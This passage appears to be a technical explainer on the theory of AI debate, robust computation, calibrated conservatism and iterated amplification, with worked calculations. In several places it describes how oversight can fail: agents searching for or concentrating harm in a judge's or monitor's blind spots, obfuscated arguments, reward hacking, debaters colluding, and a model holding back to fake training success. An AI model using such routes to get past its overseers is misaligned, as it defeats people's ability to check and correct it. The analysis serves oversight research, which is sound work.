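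The median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32 at every size. The verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries to the classifier, even when the full computation required 67 million. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took 12% as long as running the computation directly, but below about seven million views it was slower. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation.

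The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept. They chose the 50 images because the smallest version of the computation accepted the correct digit for each one with a robustness of at least 1/8. The results therefore don't show that ordinary images are robust, let alone tasks that people find hard to judge. A verifier could also have estimated a majority like this one without a prover, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol is useful only when the computation does something more complicated with the answers, and nobody has yet measured how robust such computations are. The views were also random, whereas the debaters in the 2018 experiment picked pixels to persuade the judge.

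### A guarantee for every judge, including mistaken ones

Both protocols for robust computations *relativize*, which means that their guarantees hold for every oracle. The 2018 theorem about the power of debate also relativizes, but some results about proofs with a single prover do not. The best known of these lets a weak verifier check enormous computations, but only if it can see how every step works, and nobody can write down how human judgment works. According to Guan and colleagues, the UK AISI team thinks any result about interactive proofs must relativize to matter for AI safety.

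"For every oracle" can sound like protection against a mistaken judge. No researcher cited here makes that error, but a reader might. Let $H$ be the actual judge and $O^*$ an oracle that always answers correctly. A relativizing protocol gives

$$\text{verdict} = C^{H}(x) \quad \text{with high probability, for every } H,$$

where $C^H(x)$ is the result of the computation $C$ on input $x$ with the judge's answers. The developer wants $C^{O^*}(x)$. If a judge always overlooks a missing control group, he is simply another $H$, and the protocol will faithfully reproduce the conclusion that follows from his mistake. In the experiment with digits, the protocol confirms that most views vote for a 3. It doesn't confirm that the image shows a 3.

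Robustness can close this gap if the judge makes few enough mistakes. Suppose a computation asks a fixed list of questions and is robust with $\varepsilon = 5\%$, meaning that its result stays the same if up to 5% of the correct answers are changed. If the judge is wrong on at most 2% of the questions, using the judge's answers still gives the correct result. A dishonest prover must give false answers to more than 5% of the questions to change the result. The judge makes the same errors on at most 2% of the questions, and so would reject the prover's answers on more than 3%. A random sample of 60 answers misses all of these with a probability of up to 16%, and it takes 99 samples to get below 5%. If the judge may be wrong on 5% of the questions, sampling no longer guarantees any useful protection.

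By the same calculation, if the judge is wrong on 2% of the questions, an honest prover who lists only correct answers would fail the check on 60 samples about 70% of the time, because at least one sample would be a question the judge gets wrong. A prover who predicts the judge's answers, including the mistakes, always passes. Training on the outcomes of these checks would favour the second prover, much as it favours the reporter that simulates its human labelers.

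Some guarantees hold only for certain judges. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to ask it only one question, even when the computation isn't robust. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a single false answer makes the prover's version wrong almost everywhere. Any database can in theory be put in this form, but human opinions don't naturally have it.

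### Errors that nobody can locate

Irving notes that UK AISI's debate safety case and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point, and he proposes a way to handle it. He starts from a slow procedure $M$ that consults people, typically by breaking a question into a tree of smaller ones and asking people about the smallest. The safety argument depends on the claim that $M$ is safe when real people answer, despite any errors they make. $M$ has to ask often enough to deal with noise, but asking again does not correct systematic errors.

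For those he relies on the limit described earlier, which allows wrong answers on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of some distribution of questions, in unknown places. In a discussion of UK AISI's research agenda, a member of the team sketched how a protocol could use this assumption. It would check whether some choice of wrong answers within the limit could flip the result and, if so, report uncertainty. The team member conceded that this is still a big assumption about people, but it is weaker than assuming that their errors are unbiased.

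Suppose a conclusion rests on 200 answers, 120 for and 80 against, and the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Reversing the majority takes 21 false answers. If the 1% applies to these 200 questions, there are at most two errors and the conclusion stands. But if it applies to a pool of 10,000 questions that includes these 200, there may be 100 errors, all of which could be among the 200, so the protocol would have to report uncertainty. The choice of distribution therefore matters as much as the error rate, and that choice is hard to justify when a debater influences which questions come up. If an argument needs all 200 answers to be correct, one possible error is enough to make the protocol report uncertainty, which is safe but would leave many hard questions unanswered.

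UK AISI has also asked for a protocol in which one debater can block questions that exploit a human bias, even though nobody knows where the bias lies. A commenter on the agenda doubted that such errors can be formalised in advance, because any error looks systematic to a sufficiently detailed model of the person. He thought researchers would instead need ways to learn such concepts gradually. Under Irving's assumption, nobody has to describe the errors, but someone has to estimate a limit on their number.

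### Judges who can be talked into error

Guan and colleagues model the judge as an oracle, which is a fixed function, so they assume that the judge's answer to a question doesn't depend on what the judge heard earlier. A person who has just read ten pages of clever argument may well answer differently. One can repair the model by treating everything the judge reads as part of the question. A misleading argument is then part of a question that the judge answers wrongly. But there are so many possible arguments that a capable debater could produce a misleading one every time, even if only a tiny share of them mislead the judge.

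The theorems differ in how much of what the judge reads can be written by a model. In the sampling protocols, the computation determines each question and the verifier puts it to the judge directly, so the prover cannot add a persuasive comment. But if the judge is reviewing a contract or research plan that the model wrote, the judge still reads the model's wording. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also have a version of debate in which a debater writes its own solution and a case for it. They define the answer to a question as yes if some written case exists that the full procedure would approve. A false case therefore counts as correct if it is persuasive enough to get through that procedure, even with people carefully checking every step. Shorter checks leave out much of this care, and the theorem shows that an honest debater can make up for that.

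A judge's low error rate is much less reassuring when a model can search for the errors. Suppose a judge approves one false answer in a hundred. A model that submits a false answer at random succeeds 1% of the time. If the model can predict the judge's decisions and checks 300 false answers before submitting one, it has a 95% chance of finding one the judge will approve, provided the judge's errors are independent.

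Some direct evidence suggests that training teaches models to use a grader's mistakes. In the experiment by Harris and colleagues, for instance, the model learned to agree with users' wrong sums. Sums are easy to check, though, and the researchers had deliberately set up an evaluator that could be swayed. The result shows that models can learn to exploit errors that a grader makes often, but not how readily they would find rare errors in the grading of work that experts struggle to judge.

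*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this will be a particular problem when AI agents do safety research. Optimisation would concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Their errors may not resemble human ones, so experience with human colleagues would be a poor guide. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistakes. If so, having them check one another would reduce errors much less than calculated for independent raters. These are arguments about what to expect from training, not measurements.

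### Adjusting the oversight as mistakes appear

Another approach lets overseers be wrong about individual actions and limits how often harm occurs over time. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply it to an agent that can always fall back on a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers score each possible action. The penalty $\Delta$ for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the scores of the default. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

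$$U - \lambda \Delta,$$

where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is and $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. After each action the system observes a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 and changes $\lambda$ by $\eta(\ell - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the harm rate the developer will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. Harm makes the agent more cautious, and each harmless action lets it relax a little.

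The limit on harm follows from adding up these changes. After $T$ actions, the average loss is exactly

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

If some level of caution $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ stops all harm, $\lambda$ can't rise more than one step above it, so the second term shrinks towards zero as the number of actions grows. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\eta = 0.5$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 10$, the average loss is at most 7.1% over the first 1,000 actions and 5.2% over the first 10,000. These bounds hold for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. Overman and Bayati report that weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent working against them on programming tasks. They also report that violation rates were close to the target on those tasks and in text-based games.

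The overseers don't have to agree or understand the agent's goals, but at least one must score a harmful action differently from the default. Otherwise $\Delta$ is zero and no level of caution will discourage the action. The bound also concerns an average, so it doesn't rule out a rare disaster.

The limit applies to the loss that the system observes. If a monitor misses a random fifth of harmful actions, their real rate can reach 6.25% when the target is 5%. If the agent causes only harm that the monitor misses, the system records a loss of zero and lowers $\lambda$ by 0.025 per action. If $\lambda$ started at 10, the penalty would be gone after 400 actions.

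## What do the theorems about debate guarantee?

When a lone monitor misses a harmful action, nothing else in the training process corrects the mistake. Debate adds a second AI system that earns reward for exposing what the judge would miss. Several theorems describe when an honest player can win a debate. Researchers often call the player who makes a claim Alice and the player who disputes it Bob. The theorems differ in which questions they cover, which opponents the honest player can beat and how much computation the honest player needs.

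### Debaters with unlimited computation

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They put no limit on the debaters' computation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a judge $H$ for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer to every question. The same judge working alone could solve only problems in P, which researchers believe to be a much smaller class.

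The proof turns a debate into a logical formula. If each player has one move, Alice wins when she has a statement $x_0$ that the judge accepts after every possible reply $x_1$ by Bob. Longer debates alternate in the same way:

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1,$$

where $q$ is the question, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". Every problem in PSPACE has a formula of this kind. The "for every" in front of Bob's moves is a worst case over opponents. The theorem contains no averages at all, since the honest side wins on every question against any reply.

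Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some 100-digit number. Alice states the total and a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice splits that half again, and after about 330 rounds they reach a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up in each round and test that last number for primality.

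Bob must know which half is wrong, though. The best known method for an exact count is far too slow at this size, so he needs a calculation that no real computer could finish, which the theorem allows. The theorem also lets the researcher pick a judge that suits the problem, so it doesn't establish that any particular person is a good enough judge. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only". Their further hopes are that both debaters try to tell the truth in every equilibrium and that gradient descent can find something close to an equilibrium.

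### An honest debater with a budget

In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues limited the honest side's computation. Their definition of a successful protocol fixes the honest Alice, the honest Bob and the verifier before the debate begins, and requires the honest side to be likely to win on every question against every opponent, however powerful. The honest players have to finish within a stated time, and the verifier has limits on its time and on the number of questions it asks the human oracle. A protocol is *doubly efficient* if the honest players need only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less.

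If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest side can win with certainty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for this case. In the simpler protocol, for a procedure that takes $T$ steps and uses $S$ memory, Alice describes the complete state of the computation at its midpoint, and Bob says which half contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half until they reach a single step, which the verifier checks. For a million steps, this takes 20 rounds. The honest players' time grows in proportion to $T \log T$ and the verifier's to $S \log T$, while the number of human judgments stays constant as $T$ grows.

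The other theorem uses cross-examination, in which a player can question a separate copy of a debater that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Alice writes out all $T$ steps, Bob names one that he considers wrong, and the verifier looks only at that step. The verifier's time grows with $l \log T$, where $l$ is the length of one question to the oracle, and no longer depends on how much memory the procedure uses.

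Unlimited computing power gives an opponent no advantage in these games, because an honest Bob can carry out the same procedure and compare his steps with Alice's. But Alice has to write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end with enough patience. She can't argue about the prime count by going through every number, because that argument would be far too long to write.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the verifier needs to read at most $\log_2 s + 3$ bits of the debate. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate. The verifier reads Bob's choice, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. With $2^{30}$ gates, or about a billion, the verifier reads 33 bits. The result holds on every input and against any strategy,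 but the model assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The bound also counts only the bits the verifier reads, and a person judging one step of a real argument might need to read a good deal more to understand it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debates that skip the full write-up are open to a trick called an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with an example from a 2020 post by Beth Barnes. Alice falsely claims that RSA-2048, the product of two unknown primes mentioned earlier, is prime. Bob can easily find out that she is wrong, because the Miller–Rabin test can detect that a number is composite without finding its factors.

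Instead of arguing about that test, Alice divides the numbers up to RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks a range, she divides it into ten again, and so on down to a single number. Both players know that one of her claims must be false, but neither knows the factors, and Bob would have to factor RSA-2048 to follow the false claim to the end. Even if he uses the fact that one factor lies below the square root, his chance of guessing it is less than one in $10^{300}$. The judge sees Alice defend every claim that Bob challenges.

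This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, in which Bob has unlimited ability and would factor the number. The 2023 theorems avoid the problem by making Alice write out every step. The problem remains in debates where players of limited ability break a question into parts without spelling out the whole argument, which is how most people imagine debates about hard questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments appeared on their own in earlier experiments, so the problem is not only theoretical.

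### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

In this paper's protocol, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, Bob gives a probability for every subclaim instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call Alice the prover, Bob the estimator and the game prover-estimator debate. They compare it to code review, where a reviewer often can't find the bug but can say which parts look risky, and the programmer then has to supply tests for those parts.

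Suppose the argument has $d$ levels, and each claim at one level breaks into $q$ subclaims at the next. The payments depend on $\rho$, which measures how sensitive an argument is to small errors in its parts. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no. Bob states a probability that the right answer is yes, and a trusted random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If the draw agrees with Alice, she earns $1/\rho^{d+1}$.
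2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims. She also says whether Bob's probability for the claim was too low, too high or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out what it implies for the claim.
4. Alice earns the difference between the implied answer and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one. The weight is $1/\rho^d$ in the first such round and grows by a factor of $\rho$ each time.
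5. Alice picks one subclaim to examine further. Bob's probability for it becomes the number in dispute, and the game returns to step 2.
6. At the lowest level, the human judge decides the subclaim, and Alice earns or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability at full weight.

This punishes a dishonest Bob. For example, suppose twelve studies have tested a drug, eight found that it works, and the question is whether most of them did. One level of subclaims is enough, with one per study, and $\rho$ is 4. Alice truthfully answers yes. If Bob is truthful too, he says 100% and Alice earns 1/16.

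Now suppose Bob says 50%. Alice earns 1/32 on average for her answer, and she says that his probability is too low. If Bob then describes the twelve studies correctly, they imply yes with certainty, and she earns another $1/4 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. To stay consistent with his 50%, he could instead claim that there is an even chance that two of the eight favourable studies, chosen at random, didn't find an effect. The implied answer is then yes half the time, and Alice earns nothing in this round. But he now gives each favourable study only an 87.5% chance of having found an effect. She picks one, the judge confirms that it did, and she earns the 1/8 after all. Either way she ends up with 5/32, two and a half times what she gets when Bob is truthful.

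### Stable arguments

Bob's lie hurt him because a 50-point error about the answer required a 12.5-point error about individual studies. The protocol depends on the ratio of the first error to the second, here 4, staying small. An argument is *ρ-stable* at some point if, whenever each subclaim on its own changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$.

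Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that two thirds of all studies found effective. Removing the majority would require overturning one sixth of all studies. The most efficient way is to pick that sixth at random from the favourable studies, so each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of changing while the majority disappears with certainty, which gives $\rho = 4$. If all the studies were favourable, $\rho$ would be 2. If only 51 out of 100 were, one change would remove the majority, and $\rho$ would be 51. For a chain of 100 steps that fails if any one step fails, $\rho$ is 100.

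The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The old definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others. The new one uses the probability of each subclaim alone, which is also what Bob passes on to the next round when Alice picks a subclaim. The new definition allows his errors to be correlated in any way, as in the example, where he changed studies two at a time. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's six authors, found and fixed the mistake.

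A truthful Alice needs a stable argument to win, but stopping a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. If Alice has a correct argument but can only present it in an unstable form, Bob can beat her by assigning slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, and the protocol rejects a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since one bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step by machine, and use debate for vaguer evidence.

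### What holds always and what holds on average

The main theorem has two halves, which treat the players differently. For completeness, the half about truthful Alices, suppose that on a share $1-\gamma$ of questions a single Alice can correctly answer the question and every subclaim, and that on a share $1-\gamma$ the argument is stable. Then there is an Alice who, against every Bob and on at least a share $1-2\gamma$ of questions, has an expected payoff of at least

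$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}.$$

This is a worst case over opponents, with no limit on Bob's computation, but it leaves out up to $2\gamma$ of the questions. Soundness, the half about dishonest Alices, says that for every Alice there is a Bob who holds her average payoff over questions to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[\text{payoff}] \;\le\; \frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

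Here $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, and $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. This bound does not rule out a question on which Alice wins with a lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and think an average-case analysis is necessary here, though they haven't proved that it is.

The order in which the players' strategies are fixed also matters. In the 2023 definition, a single honest Bob, fixed in advance, beats every Alice. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's strategy is fixed first, and the theorem shows that some Bob can cope with her, but that Bob may fail against a different Alice.

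This Bob only needs to give probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, so he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose she breaks a false claim into 100 subclaims, of which one is false, and neither of them can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This agrees with his view that the whole claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency check. Whichever subclaim she picks next will probably turn out to be true. If so, she gains at most a hundredth of a point, because Bob gave it a 99% chance of being true, and the weights reduce that gain further.

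The proof's upper bound on Bob's size, and so on the computation he needs, contains the factor $2^{3q}$, because he has to give a probability for every combination. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat $q$ as a small constant. Yet the protocol saves work only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, so it suits claims with many parts. The bound also grows with $1/\eta^2$. A real Bob might need much less computation than the bound allows.

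The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice can distinguish them from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, since each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how training would find him.

A second theorem in the paper is about equilibrium. Alice commits to a strategy, Bob responds, and neither can gain more than a small amount $\alpha$ by changing. Under suitable conditions on the arguments, in every such equilibrium

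$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[\text{Alice's answer is right}] > 1 - 5\varepsilon.$$

The 5 comes from comparing two payoffs. Let $w$ be the share of questions that Alice gets wrong in equilibrium. A truthful Alice could earn at least $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$, where the $2\varepsilon$ allows for questions on which the conditions fail. The actual Alice earns at most $(1-w)/\rho^{d+1} + \eta + \alpha$, and since this is an equilibrium, she can't be more than $\alpha$ worse off than the truthful one. Rearranging gives

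$$w \le 2\varepsilon + (\eta + 2\alpha)\,\rho^{d+1} < 5\varepsilon,$$

since the theorem sets $\eta$ to $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$ and requires $\alpha$ to be smaller than that.

For an argument with five levels and $\rho = 4$, $\rho^{d+1}$ is 4,096. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time if neither player can gain more than about 0.0000024 by switching strategy and each condition on the arguments fails on no more than about one question in 410,000. Training would have to come very close to equilibrium for the theorem to apply. The guarantee covers every equilibrium, including the worst, but it averages over questions, so the up to 5% of wrong answers could include the questions that matter most. The newer protocol by Li and colleagues, described earlier, is meant to remove these errors by making honesty the best strategy on every question.

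| Result | Questions | Opponents | Computation the honest player needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original theorem (2018) | Every question | Every opponent | Unlimited |
| Doubly-efficient debate with a consistent oracle (2023) | Every question | Every opponent | About that of the procedure under debate |
| Prover-estimator debate, truthful Alice | At least a share $1-2\gamma$ | Every Bob | Enough to answer every subclaim |
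| Prover-estimator debate, truthful Bob | Average over questions | One Alice, fixed before Bob | More than Alice, by a factor that grows steeply with $q$ |
| Prover-estimator debate in equilibrium | More than a share $1-5\varepsilon$ answered correctly | The equilibrium opponent | As in the two rows above |

### What debate experiments measure

Experimenters count how often a judge reaches the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few laypeople know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before the debate and again after reading it. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing gives 50%. When a single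 adviser argued for one statement, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The researchers also asked judges about a related statement that the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their test gave a p-value of 1.0, so the rise is no evidence of a real effect, although they describe it as the benefit carrying over. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed the usual threshold for significance.

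*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming and logic problems whose answers a program can check. A strong model solved each problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. For three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the model that wrote the solution, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

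Rebuttals made no measurable difference in that study, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The theorems rely on debaters narrowing a dispute over many rounds until the judge can settle one small step. The experiment shows that a second opinion helps a weak judge, but it did not test that mechanism. The models also hadn't trained as debaters, so the result doesn't show what longer debates would do during training.

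In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent to measure how the outcome depends on the gap in ability. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points lower is expected to score about 9%. They estimated that if weaker models oversaw stronger ones in a chain, over a total gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and at most 13.5% of the time in the other three games. Judges improved with general ability, while debaters stayed about equally persuasive. Engels and colleagues assume that the two debaters oppose each other, and they warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

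Few experiments train the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite two from 2026. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what the developer intended.

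An older experiment, Irving and colleagues' test with six-pixel views of digits mentioned earlier, comes closer to the quantifiers in the theorems. Two players took turns choosing which pixels to show the judge, a classifier. The honest player argued for the true digit, and the researchers played nine games for each image, one for each false digit the other player could claim. The honest player got the point only if it won all nine, which it did on 88.9% of images. The same classifier recognised only 59.4% from random pixels. The 88.9% figure is a worst case over lies and an average over images. A search program chose the moves, so the players were not trained.

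With random pixels, the classifier's errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8 was particularly easy. A few weak spots in the judge accounted for most of the liar's wins, and the average accuracy of 59.4% did not show where they were.

### A fooled judge does not refute a theorem

Such results don't contradict the theorems. The honest side is supposed to win, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the false statement more often after a debate. But as explained earlier, the theorems let the judge's answers define what is correct, so a mistaken judge is consistent with them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) also point out this definition of correctness in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

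The experiments differ from the models in other ways too. A judge in Carro and colleagues' study reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, whereas the verifier in the 2023 protocol checks one step that Bob points to. The debaters were also an ordinary language model following instructions, with no claim that it played optimally. A theorem fails when its proof has a gap, as happened with the earlier version of prover-estimator debate, and judging data could not have revealed that error.

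By the same reasoning, the rise in human accuracy doesn't confirm any of the theorems. Both kinds of result are evidence about whether people or AI models judge well enough to stand in for the oracle. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and that a debater might open with a false statement the judge already believed. They thought debate would work above some level of judging ability, and that only experiments could show whether people are above it. A fooled judge is evidence that the judge is below that level, and fairly direct evidence if the judge only had to settle one small step.

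Zhang and colleagues model a single AI system and a human judge who checks its claims and can make mistakes. Anyone applying the model has to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the judge carries out a check wrongly. The resulting bound on false acceptance holds for each claim and for every strategy the AI system could use. An experiment on judges could show that the limits chosen for an application are wrong, which would invalidate the guarantee for that application.

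### Honest in equilibrium, honest after training

The opposite mistake is to read a theorem as a guarantee about the trained model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues come close to this in their 2026 discussion, where they write that their result intuitively demonstrates that debate rules can be designed so that training to win "leads to correct behavior of the final trained models in most cases". The theorem shows that Alice is right in most cases if the players are in an approximate equilibrium. Earlier in the paper they state this condition correctly, referring to training methods that converge to such equilibria. The proof doesn't address whether training a neural network converges that closely.

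They also suggest that a developer can tell from Alice's payoff whether training has succeeded, but this works only if Bob is close to his best response. In the example of the twelve studies, Alice might wrongly answer no while a poorly trained Bob puts the probability of yes at 80% instead of 100%. Her answer then matches the random draw a fifth of the time and earns $1/16 \times 0.2 = 0.0125$ on average. She next says that Bob's 80% is too low, which is true. If Bob describes the studies correctly, she earns $1/4 \times 0.2 = 0.05$. Her total is 0.0625, or 1/16, the same as a truthful Alice earns against a perfect Bob.

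Alice still has an incentive to answer truthfully, since a truthful answer would have earned her 0.1 against this Bob. But a developer who saw only the payoff couldn't tell the two cases apart. The paper recommends updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns mainly from debates against a strong opponent. This would help by making a near-best Bob more likely, but it wouldn't show that training had found one. A model that was holding back on purpose, as described earlier, could make it look as though training had found one when it hadn't.

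Even debaters that learn to be honest may not stay honest. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that goes back to lying. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing itself, used such a pool, but later versions didn't need one. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge to optimal play.

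The equilibrium theorem also concerns questions drawn from the distribution $\mu$, with Bob and the judge present. But Irving and colleagues proposed that, once trained, a system could answer without a debate. In the 2023 version, debates continue after training but without human feedback, and people trust Alice's output as long as Bob raises no objection. If Alice answers 95% of training questions correctly, she may still do worse on new kinds of questions, and if Bob has learned to miss her errors, he won't object to them.

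## What does iterated amplification preserve from one step to the next?

Iterated amplification uses human supervision to produce training data and then discards the record, whereas a debate leaves a transcript that a judge can examine. Each round of amplification leaves only a model that imitates a person working with copies of the previous model. An argument that the final model is safe therefore has to show that some good property survives every round.

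### One round of training

Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the person, $X$ for the model and $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for $H$ working with several copies of $X$. One of their five test tasks uses a fixed shuffle $\sigma$ of 64 items and asks where item $x$ ends up after $k$ shuffles. If $k$ is 40, $H$ asks one copy where $x$ is after 20 shuffles, receives the answer $y$, and asks another copy where $y$ goes in 20 more:

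$$\sigma^{40}(x) = \sigma^{20}\big(\sigma^{20}(x)\big).$$

Questions about 20 shuffles split into questions about 10, and so on down to a single shuffle, which $H$ can look up. Four processes run at the same time:

1. $H$ answers sampled questions with the help of $X$, and the system records every subquestion and answer.
2. A separate model, $H'$, learns from these records to do $H$'s part of the work.
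3. $H'$ and $X$ together answer many more questions.
4. $X$ learns to predict those answers directly, without any subquestions.

Iterated amplification never builds the full tree of subquestions. In each round, $H$ splits a question into one level of subquestions, and $X$ answers them using what it learned in earlier rounds instead of splitting them further. The Go program AlphaZero learned in a similar way, by imitating a search that used its own current version, but the rules of Go determined who had won. In amplification, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how $H$ splits questions and combines the replies, and nothing outside the process defines it.

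On the five tasks, models learned almost as fast with amplification as with ordinary training on correct answers, but amplification used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, because a question at one level needs several correct answers from the level below.

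In these experiments, a hand-written program played $H$. It made no mistakes and always received correct answers to its requests for basic facts. When subanswers were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of guessing. Christiano and colleagues chose the training questions so that every subquestion had a reasonable chance of appearing among them. The results therefore show that the loop can be stable when supervision is perfect and subquestions are familiar.

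### The induction and its three gaps

The argument for safety is inductive. It starts with a careful person, who gives good answers to simple questions. If a trustworthy person works with copies of a trustworthy model, together they should be trustworthy and somewhat more capable. A new model that imitates them should also be trustworthy and more capable, and the process can then repeat with that model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this imitative amplification and describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

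If the property is accuracy, a simple bound shows where the induction can leak. Let $e_n$ be the chance that the model gets a question wrong after round $n$, and let each question have $b$ subquestions. Then

$$e_{n+1} \le h + b\,e_n + \delta,$$

where $h$ is the chance that the person errs although every subanswer is right, and $\delta$ is the chance that the new model departs from the pair it imitates.

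The term $h$ concerns judge errors. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person comparing two designs for a public transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks. If the person never thinks to ask how each design serves disabled passengers, the omission goes into the training data in every round. More copies of the model won't correct it, because they only answer the questions they receive. The induction requires a limit on such errors and some assurance that they don't fall on the steps that matter most.

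The term $\delta$ concerns policies and training outcomes. More than one policy can fit the training questions, and a small $\delta$ on those questions doesn't show which one the training run produced.

An average error rate over past questions is enough for $e_n$ only if future subquestions resemble those questions. Suppose that 1% of the training questions are cost estimates, and the model gets a tenth of those wrong and everything else right. Its average error rate is 0.1%, but if the person splits a question about transit into ten cost estimates, at least one will be wrong about 65% of the time.

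That becomes harder to ensure when the system writes the subquestions, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated $X$ might do so. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) proposes training a stronger AI to break tasks into parts that a human-level AI can judge, on the grounds that human decomposition is hard to scale. If a system that writes its copies' subquestions preferred a particular wrong conclusion, it could look for subquestions that the copies answer wrongly, much as a dishonest debater can look for a decomposition whose flaw nobody can find. The induction then needs a claim about every subquestion the system could write.

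*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that the induction only has to hold for models that training passes through, not for every possible model. If an earlier, trusted version can reliably inspect models up to some number of steps ahead, it can search the saved versions for the point where bad behaviour first appeared, and training can restart from just before it. This replaces a worst case over policies with a claim about training outcomes, and the method depends on the trusted version recognising the behaviour.

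### Counting the errors

If each question has ten subquestions, the starting error rate is 0.1%, and $h$ and $\delta$ together add another 0.1% each round, the bound on the model's error rate is 1.1% after one round and 11.1% after two. After three rounds the bound is above 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate.

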